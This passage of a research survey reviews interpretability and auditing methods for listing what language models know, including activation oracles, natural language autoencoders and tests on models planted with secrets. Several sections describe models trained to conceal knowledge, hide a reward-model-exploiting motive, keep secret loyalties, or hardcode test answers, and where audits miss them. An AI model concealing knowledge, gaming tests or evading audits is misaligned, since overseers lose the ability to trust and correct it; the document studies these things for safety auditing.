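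The reasons for this change are partly practical. Models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down, and the team needs to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. Lindsey reports, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Research on dictionaries continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on sparse autoencoders as recently as June. But no major group now seems to rely on a complete list of features to show that a model is safe.

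### Recognising a topic and knowing about it

Sonnet's dictionaries contain features for biological weapons, lying and hidden backdoors in software. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into these features, since knowing about lies is different from being able to lie or actually lying. Similarly, a model has to recognise a question about biological weapons to refuse it, so a developer should expect to find a feature for them even in a model that couldn't help anyone build such a weapon.

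A feature normally stands for a topic, whereas a fact triple also needs a relation and an object. Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on photographs of the bridge. But it doesn't show whether Sonnet knows the bridge's length or opening date. Two models with equally good features for the bridge could differ in whether they know these facts.

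The link between features and word frequency widens this gap for hazards. A nerve agent that newspapers often mention without explaining how it is made could easily get its own feature. A production method described in only a few technical papers probably wouldn't, even if the model had learned it.

A few features seem to represent abilities. One was active at the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that only called another function to do the adding. When the researchers amplified it on code that did something else, Sonnet responded as if they had asked it to add. This links the feature to an operation the model performs, which is better evidence of a skill than the feature's label alone. But researchers would still have to test Sonnet on addition problems to find out whether it adds correctly.

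## Translating activations into sentences

A sentence can state a fact because it can include the relation between things, which a lens's list of words and a dictionary feature's label both leave out. Some researchers therefore train verbalizers, which are language models that describe the activations of another model, called the target, in sentences.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5, building on a method that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2024. Each oracle starts as a copy of its target. To use one, a researcher runs the target on a text, saves some activations from one layer, and writes a prompt such as

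Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

Each of the first three question marks holds the place of one saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer it came from. The oracle then generates its answer as usual.

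The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about instructions the target was given, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, it predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations. These examples need no labels, so researchers can produce them from any text.

Oracles rarely answer "I don't know" because they aren't trained to. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked the same question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. They tested this on models trained to conceal a secret word. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. With the filter, 94.3% of the answers kept were right, but it kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases, so right answers fell to about 18% of all cases. An inventory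 made this way would contain few false positives but would lose about 60% of the correct entries that single answers would give.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that, unlike an oracle, doesn't need someone to think of a question. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

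The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being read. An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first train both models on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these summaries by reading a passage that breaks off partway and describing what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the target's activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

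The two models then train together without summaries. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns z into a vector R(z). The loss is the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. A further penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its original style of writing. The researchers report the result as a share of variance:

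variance explained = 1 − loss / average of |h − average activation|²

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means it is perfect. Training on summaries gave 0.3–0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6–0.8.

### Whether the explanations are true

The training rewards explanations that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

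The researchers also tested whether an explanation reflects something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes elsewhere, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. When they added the difference to Claude's activation, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

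However, when Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the explanations' claims about the input text against the text itself, it found that a substantial share were false. This share stayed roughly level throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Such errors are a problem for listing what a model knows, because facts consist largely of these details.

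True claims recurred more often at neighbouring tokens, and deleting them harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Later work helps explain why good reconstructions can come with false details. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a reconstructor to compare explanations of the same activation. It ranked the true explanation above one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the true explanation by a single false claim, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time. With just 35 such comparisons, that rate is hard to distinguish from chance.

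Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a text identifies an activation. An inaccurate text could pass this test, just as "the man in the red hat" may be enough to find someone in a crowd even if his hat is orange.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims one at a time in explanations from an autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the result suggests the reconstruction score depends mainly on an explanation's gist.

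One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added such a reward during a short final phase of training, and the explanations' claims about the text became more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the explanations became vague instead. The judge that gives the reward can check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so the reward can't directly train the verbalizer to describe the target model's knowledge accurately.

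### An automated audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's training included invented research describing 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. One bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

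Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. The choice of layer also mattered, since the sentences produced by autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models.

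The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained the invented research. The result shows that the method can reveal concealed knowledge, but not whether that knowledge came from the activations or the verbalizer's weights.

### Whose knowledge appears in the text

This uncertainty is the central objection to verbalizers. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, define privileged information as what a model's internals reveal but black-box access, such as prompting, does not. A verbalizer could answer correctly without privileged information, either by recovering the input text from the activations and restating it, or by identifying the subject and answering from information stored in its own weights.

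Two methods predate the oracles in *Activation Oracles*: the trained verbalizer by Pan and colleagues, and Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a model without training it to read them. In a test on questions about simple facts, such as a country's currency, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, the trained verbalizer averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the input text and the question also averaged 64%.

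Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Llama again averaged 64% when it answered from the reconstructed text. Questions of this kind therefore can't establish that the verbalizer used any of the target's knowledge, though it may have.

To tell the two models' knowledge apart, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and controlled which model learned about these people. The table shows average accuracy across six attributes.

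| Which model learned the facts | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Target and verbalizer | 24% | 35% |
| Verbalizer only | 27% | 37% |

The last row shows contamination, because the target had never learned these facts and a faithful translation of its activations could not have contained them. Some of the right answers may be guesses, since the experiments in the last two rows used at most ten possible values for each attribute. The experiment in the first row used more values, which made lucky guesses less likely. Even correct guesses would be false entries in an inventory of the target's knowledge.

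Karvonen and colleagues had already responded to an earlier version of this objection. They taught the open models facts about 100 invented people, then tested oracles trained only on the original models. Given activations from a sentence containing just a person's name, the oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, although varying the training mixture made no clear difference for that model.

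This is good evidence that an oracle can read some facts it doesn't know itself. But it only weakly supports using oracles to build an inventory, because asking the models directly would have listed far more facts than using the oracle. The models that had learned the facts answered over 80% of open-ended questions about them correctly.

Autoencoders provide similar evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on the original models to versions later trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations named the word at 14–27% of token positions. The verbalizers had not been trained on these secrets, though the hints may have helped them infer the word.

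Bazzani and Mossing found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 could judge a writer's native language, age group or historical period better from explanations of its own activations than from the writing itself. The explanations therefore contained more than Qwen could report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the information was available without reading activations.

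### Controls

The easiest control is to ask the oracle the same question without activations. Arya Jakkli and colleagues did this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), which tests oracles on a range of safety-related tasks. In a case study on subjects that Chinese models censor, an oracle for Qwen3 gave information about the Tiananmen Square protests and the persecution of Falun Gong that Qwen3's own answers conceal, but it sometimes gave more without activations. The facts were already in its weights from Qwen's original training, and training it as an oracle had apparently weakened its censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this control as a standard check.

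Another control keeps the words the same but changes the information the target model has. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3 either a complete puzzle or one with a necessary detail missing, then inserted identical neutral phrases into its reasoning. They gave the oracle the activations at those phrases and asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests that it relied on the words rather than on Qwen3's internal state.

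For factual knowledge, Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently. If adding the target's activations moves the verbalizer's answer towards the target's, the activations probably contributed to the answer. This test works even when the target is wrong, which is useful because an inventory should include false beliefs.

### What a translated fact is worth

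The figures from Li and colleagues show how little a correct sentence may prove. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that the target knows a fact, and a trained verbalizer that knows the fact states it. Such a verbalizer was right 24% of the time when the target had learned the facts and 27% when it hadn't, so the chance that the target knows the fact is now

24 / (24 + 27) ≈ 47%

The auditor has learned almost nothing from the sentence. An oracle that couldn't have known the fact itself provides better evidence. If it states the right fact 14% of the time when the target knows it and 5% of the time by luck, the chance that the target knows the fact rises to 14 / (14 + 5), or about 74%. That is still too low to add the fact to the list without another check.

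Repeating the question doesn't solve this problem, because a verbalizer that has itself learned the fact may output it every time. Contaminated answers could therefore easily pass the agreement filter that Bauer and colleagues used.

Contamination matters less when the verbalizer is a recent copy of the target, since the target probably encodes most of what the copy knows. But if the activations contribute nothing, the auditor is only sampling answers from a retrained copy. The copy can also know things that the target doesn't. For example, a developer might train a hazardous fact out of a model and then audit it with a verbalizer copied from the earlier version. The verbalizer could still state the fact, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the removal had failed. A verbalizer trained on summaries written by a stronger model could also learn facts that its target never learned.

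### Present use

Anthropic mainly uses autoencoders to suggest possible causes of odd behaviour, which researchers then check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned the language well before Claude switched to it. This helped the researchers find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bazzani and Mossing, autoencoders revealed cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

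The computation required limits wider use. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reading one activation for each of the 6.1 million subjects in the GPT-4.1 crawl would produce about 3 billion tokens of explanation, and someone would still have to check the claims.

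Monitoring requires less accuracy than compiling an inventory, because even a warning with some wrong details can prompt a closer look at a conversation. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, the company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

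## Tests on models whose secret is known

No complete list exists of what a model knows, so researchers test methods on secrets they have planted. They train a model to hold a known piece of information and not reveal it, then check whether an auditor using a given method can find it. The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 for a hidden motive, described in the previous section, was one such test.

Since the researchers know the secret, they can count how often prompting and reading internals each find it on the same task. They can also check for false alarms by applying either method to the original model, which never learned the secret.

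### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. The word-game models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word doesn't appear in their training data, so they must infer it from examples of hints. The gender models learned from answers that assume the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but they deny knowing the user's gender. The hidden-instruction model gets its secret from the prompt rather than its weights. The prompt includes an extra instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction, for example by writing its answer as a telegram, but doesn't reveal it.

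The hidden-instruction model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the others are versions of Gemma 2 9B. On tasks that require the secret, these models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret.

The auditor was a smaller language model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It was told what kind of secret to look for, such as a secret word. In each trial, it received a prompt, the tested model's reply and the output of one method. Depending on the secret, it then made one guess at the word, chose between two genders, or made five guesses at the instruction. GPT-4 scored how close in meaning the best of the five guesses was to the real instruction.

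### Prompting compared with reading internals

The table shows the results when the prompt asked for the secret outright. Guessing would get the gender right half the time.

| What the auditor saw besides the reply | Secret word (% right) | Hidden instruction (score out of 100) | User's gender (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Similarity to token embeddings | 3 | 52 | 58 |
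| Sparse autoencoder, feature descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Sparse autoencoder, tokens | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Reply with noise added to the activations | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| Reply after many example conversations | 2 | 18 | 56 |
| Reply that the auditor began for the model | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| User's next message, written by the model | 7 | 97 | 98 |

Two prompting methods did much better than the others on the instruction and the gender. One writes the start of the model's reply, and the other has the model write the user's next message. The second assumes that training mainly teaches the model to keep the secret in the assistant's replies, so the model may reveal it when writing as someone else. Neither method worked well on the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word itself, and success rates rose when the researchers adapted the prompts to get around this.

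No single way of reading internals was best for all three secrets. Feature descriptions were best for the gender, and the logit lens was best for the word. Similarity to token embeddings, which compares an activation with the starting vector of every token, was best for the instruction. An auditor who didn't know what form the secret took wouldn't know which method to trust.

Secrets are hard to read from a model's internals during refusals, because the model can refuse without using its secret. Cywiński and colleagues say this is why the secret was active in only a fraction of these replies. For the secret word, reading internals worked much better when the prompts asked for a hint, which the model can't give without using the word. The next table shows results for ordinary requests like these. The figures in brackets are from trials where the auditor saw the same replies but with readings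 from the original model.

| What the auditor saw besides the reply | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 24 | 52 |
| Logit lens | 84 (19) | 19 (13) | 68 (52) |
| Similarity to token embeddings | 85 (30) | 49 (27) | 56 (49) |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature descriptions | 62 (19) | 20 (6) | 85 (50) |
| Sparse autoencoder, tokens | 85 (9) | 35 (14) | 58 (42) |

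The lens doubled the auditor's success rate at guessing the word. When the readings came from the original model instead, the rate fell well below the 42% that the auditor achieved from the hints alone. The irrelevant words led it away from answers it would otherwise have got right, so false entries can do harm even when the auditor also has good evidence.

When the secret was a hidden instruction and the requests were ordinary, the auditor did slightly worse with either the logit lens or the sparse autoencoder feature descriptions than with the reply alone. Cywiński and colleagues' claim that both methods consistently help the auditor is therefore not quite true of the hidden instruction.

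Karvonen and colleagues later tried activation oracles on the same kinds of model. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the oracles named the word 21% of the time, more often than any method in the first table. On the hidden instruction they scored 59, a little above the best earlier method that read internals but far below prompting. Part of their lead on the word may come from having a better model make the guess, since the oracle is a copy of the 9-billion-parameter target, while the lens readings were given to a 4-billion-parameter auditor.

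### An agent that chooses what to ask

In those tests, the researchers chose the method and the auditor only had to guess. A real audit also involves deciding what to ask and following up on the results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this broader task on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. These are habits rather than stored facts, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well each method can list what a model knows.

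The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The tougher one penalised confessions as well as rewarding replies that gave nothing away.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every run, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

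With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts at once, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same prompting techniques without the helper made almost no difference. Steering the model's activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only on some models. The table shows their average effect by type of training.

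| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Chat alone | Effect of the five activation tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 40.2% | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | 33.5% | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Tougher | not stated | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Tougher | not stated | −3.8 points |

No tool added more than 2.1 points on the models in the last row. The best tool, which has the model continue plain text, reached 86.6% on the models in the first row. Those models had learned their behaviour from plain text, so the high score may be due in large part to how the researchers planted that behaviour.

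Activation oracles were among the best of the activation tools. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they could be useful in particular cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two prompting tools.

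### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool on its own by giving its output to a language model and asking what behaviour the output suggested. Some tools that provided good evidence didn't help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of runs, agents with a tool for having the model continue plain text never used it. Other tools distracted the agents. One provided summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, and agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as usual. Many then pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

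Agents also failed to recognise correct evidence. One model cheats on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its program. The sparse autoencoder's list included a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Anyone compiling an inventory would face this difficulty constantly, because confirming a suspected item is much easier than noticing it in a long list of features.

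The scoring was also lenient because it did not penalize wrong predictions. A run could contain nine of them and still count as a success, so the 58% success rate is weak evidence about false positives. Some of the predictions scored as wrong might describe real quirks of the original model, which the researchers did not remove.

Models with planted secrets can also have unintended faults. Because of a data error, many of the models with tougher training learned to finish a reply and then write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

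### Detecting concealment from text alone

An auditor might settle for learning whether a model is concealing anything at all. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to detect concealment from a model's writing. They used further training or an instruction in the prompt to make models hide their knowledge of a harmless topic, such as athletes or wars. The models then wrote short stories on unrelated subjects, and the classifiers labelled each story as coming from a concealing model or an honest one.

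On models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifiers were 98% accurate for concealment by training but only 63% accurate for concealment by prompt, where guessing would give 50%. Training had made the models less fluent and more repetitive, which made the concealment easier to detect. Ten graduate students did about as well as the classifiers on concealment by prompt, at 64%, but they hardly agreed with one another about individual stories.

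Models prompted to conceal something got harder to detect as they grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifiers did no better than guessing, even after training on stories from the model under test. Larger classifiers didn't help. Models trained to conceal something were easy to detect at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters.

Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at concealing knowledge, but their evidence does not establish this. The failed classifiers gave the same answer for every story, so they may not have learned the task, and a different detector might do better. The classifiers also read only text, so the result doesn't show whether activations would reveal the concealment. Prompting a model to conceal knowledge leaves its weights unchanged, so an auditor with direct access can run it without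 the prompt. Still, the result means that ordinary-looking text on other subjects is poor evidence that a large model is not concealing knowledge.

### Traces left by brief training

Concealment instilled by training is easy to detect, which points to a wider problem with planted secrets. Brief training on one subject may leave marks that knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, does not.

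Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 models with planted facts or behaviours. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

difference at position j = average of (fine-tuned activation at j − original activation at j)

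The texts were unrelated to the planted subject, but when the researchers turned the differences into tokens, 20–80% of the top 20 were related to it. For a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, the list included "Culinary". Adding the difference to a model's activations while it wrote also made its answers resemble the training data. *Diff Mining* reports similar signs of the planted subject in the scores that models give to output tokens, again on unrelated text.

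An agent that had these readings and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with the readings scored at least 4 out of 5, which usually required specific facts, for only 30% of the models.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its errors by keeping that subject active whatever the input. Removing the difference made three models worse at predicting their training documents, which fits this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When the two kinds of text were mixed equally, no agent averaged above the grade for naming the general subject, but the extra text sometimes weakened the planted belief too. Ordinary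 chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

These traces affect some of the earlier results more than others. Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data to avoid them, so their readings probably reflect the secret itself. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged less directly. Subtracting activations also requires a copy of the model from before it was trained on the secret. No useful copy exists for facts absorbed in pretraining, because an untrained model contains no knowledge.

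Planted facts can also be harder to read. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people. The models answered most open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. Such facts may be less firmly represented in the activations than ordinary knowledge, so the tests could understate how well oracles read what a model learned in pretraining.

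### Secrets that nobody planted for a test

Several Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects. The models occasionally answer correctly anyway, which shows that they hold some of the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on these subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

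Having the model write the user's message, which worked best in the planted tests, gave less accurate answers here than simply asking. The methods that worked well were showing the model truthful answers to unrelated questions, having it continue plain text, and training it further on honest answers unrelated to the censored subjects. For the smaller model, this training raised the share of facts that appeared across ten answers per question from 26% to 73%. The two best prompting methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed all the false answers.

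Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that sparse autoencoders helped, since most features only reflected the words in the text. So outside the tests with planted secrets, getting a model to talk still generally worked better than reading its features, although the best prompt changed.

The 73% comes closer to measuring coverage than any result from the planted tests. It may be too low as a share of what the model knows, because the model may never have learned some facts on the list. It also covers only the questions the researchers chose.

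### What the auditor already knew

In tests with planted secrets, the auditor knows there is something to find and often what kind of thing it is. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), audits based on prompting missed a planted loyalty until the researchers told the auditor whom the model served. Someone trying to list a model's unknown knowledge does not have this kind of information.

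Finding one item is also much easier than listing everything. The gender test has two possible answers, so solving it takes only one of the billions of bits a model can store. To measure coverage properly, researchers would have to plant many facts and count how many a method lists without any hint about where to look. The tests on invented people come closest, with six facts about each person, but the researchers supplied the name and asked about a particular attribute.

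## Auditing a model for dangerous knowledge

An auditor may want to know whether a model holds hazardous facts, whether it can combine them into a workable plan, whether it will reveal them to a user, and whether that would help the user do harm. Each question needs different evidence.

| Question | Methods that bear on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model hold the facts? | Knowledge tests, crawls, lenses, dictionary features, verbalizers, searches of the training data | No method gives a complete list |
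| Can it combine them? | Long tasks, and experts working with a version that rarely refuses | Slow, and experts disagree |
| Will it say them? | Refusal tests on the released version, with its filters | Behaviour can change from day to day |
| Would that help someone do harm? | Trials comparing people with and without the model | Expensive, and soon out of date |

A model can hold a fact and refuse to state it, or give correct instructions that a beginner can't carry out. It can also help with something it never learned, for example by explaining a document the user found elsewhere. Reading internals provides evidence almost only about whether the model holds the facts. Even then, a dictionary feature for toxins may only mean that the model recognises the subject, which it must do to refuse.

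### From question sets to expert panels

In 2024 Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues published *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test knowledge close to the hazardous facts, because a public test of the facts themselves would have spread them. A model that does badly probably also lacks the more dangerous knowledge, but a high score doesn't show whether a model has it.

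A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the answers. Guessing gets a quarter of them right, and a model can answer some questions through shortcuts. When Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reused the biology questions in 2025, they also reported results on a subset that excluded the questions with shortcuts.

Much of this kind of testing is no longer adequate for newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam that includes images, while human experts averaged 0.221. A score that far above the experts' is good evidence that the model knows a lot of virology, but it doesn't show how much the model could help someone who wanted to cause harm.

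Anthropic bases its decisions on two thresholds for what a model could help people do. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

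Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September. This is mainly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The assessments of both models therefore depend largely on the tests of Mythos 5.1.

To separate what Mythos 5.1 can do from what it will say, Anthropic ran many of these tests on an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, so the scores may slightly understate what the model can do. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

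Experts in biological and chemical defence worked through harmful scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2 (saves an expert meaningful time). Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. This wide disagreement suggests the ratings depend on the expert's questions and standards as well as on the model.

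The expert reviewers found Mythos 5.1 very reliable at summarising published research. However, it lacked new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and was overconfident, sometimes giving figures that turned out to be guesses. It usually corrected its plans when someone challenged them, but users without the right expertise tended to carry the errors forward. A list of the facts the model knows would show none of these weaknesses, so even an excellent list could have made it look more dangerous than the reviewers found it to be.

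In another exercise, by contrast, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team included a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in using language models. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and the best team of general microbiologists scored higher than one expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, no team worked without it, so the exercise relies on the participants' estimates of how much it helped.

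Anthropic repeated this kind of exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he asks what score would have crossed the threshold, and he isn't convinced that this approach would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it matters. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, also notes that the judgement depends on tests that take a lot of human work.

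All the chemical and biological tests that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 rely on what the model writes, not on its activations or weights. Testing written output makes sense for judging whether a model can replace a specialist, but it is unlikely to reveal a hazard that experts don't think to explore.

### What the model will say, and to whom

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models' refusals change over time. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts, which experts sorted into topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, topics that should be open only to verified researchers, and harmless biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio had earlier found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so it now repeats the test regularly. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' scores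 hardly changed, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

A jump like that could come from a change to the filters around a model, without any change in what the model knows. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. An inventory of hazardous facts would be the same for both, but a refusal test on Fable would be weak evidence of what a Mythos user could obtain.

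### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The most direct way to find out whether a model's answers help people is to give the model to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, as they report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

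The participants attempted five tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no instructions or technical help. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

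This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

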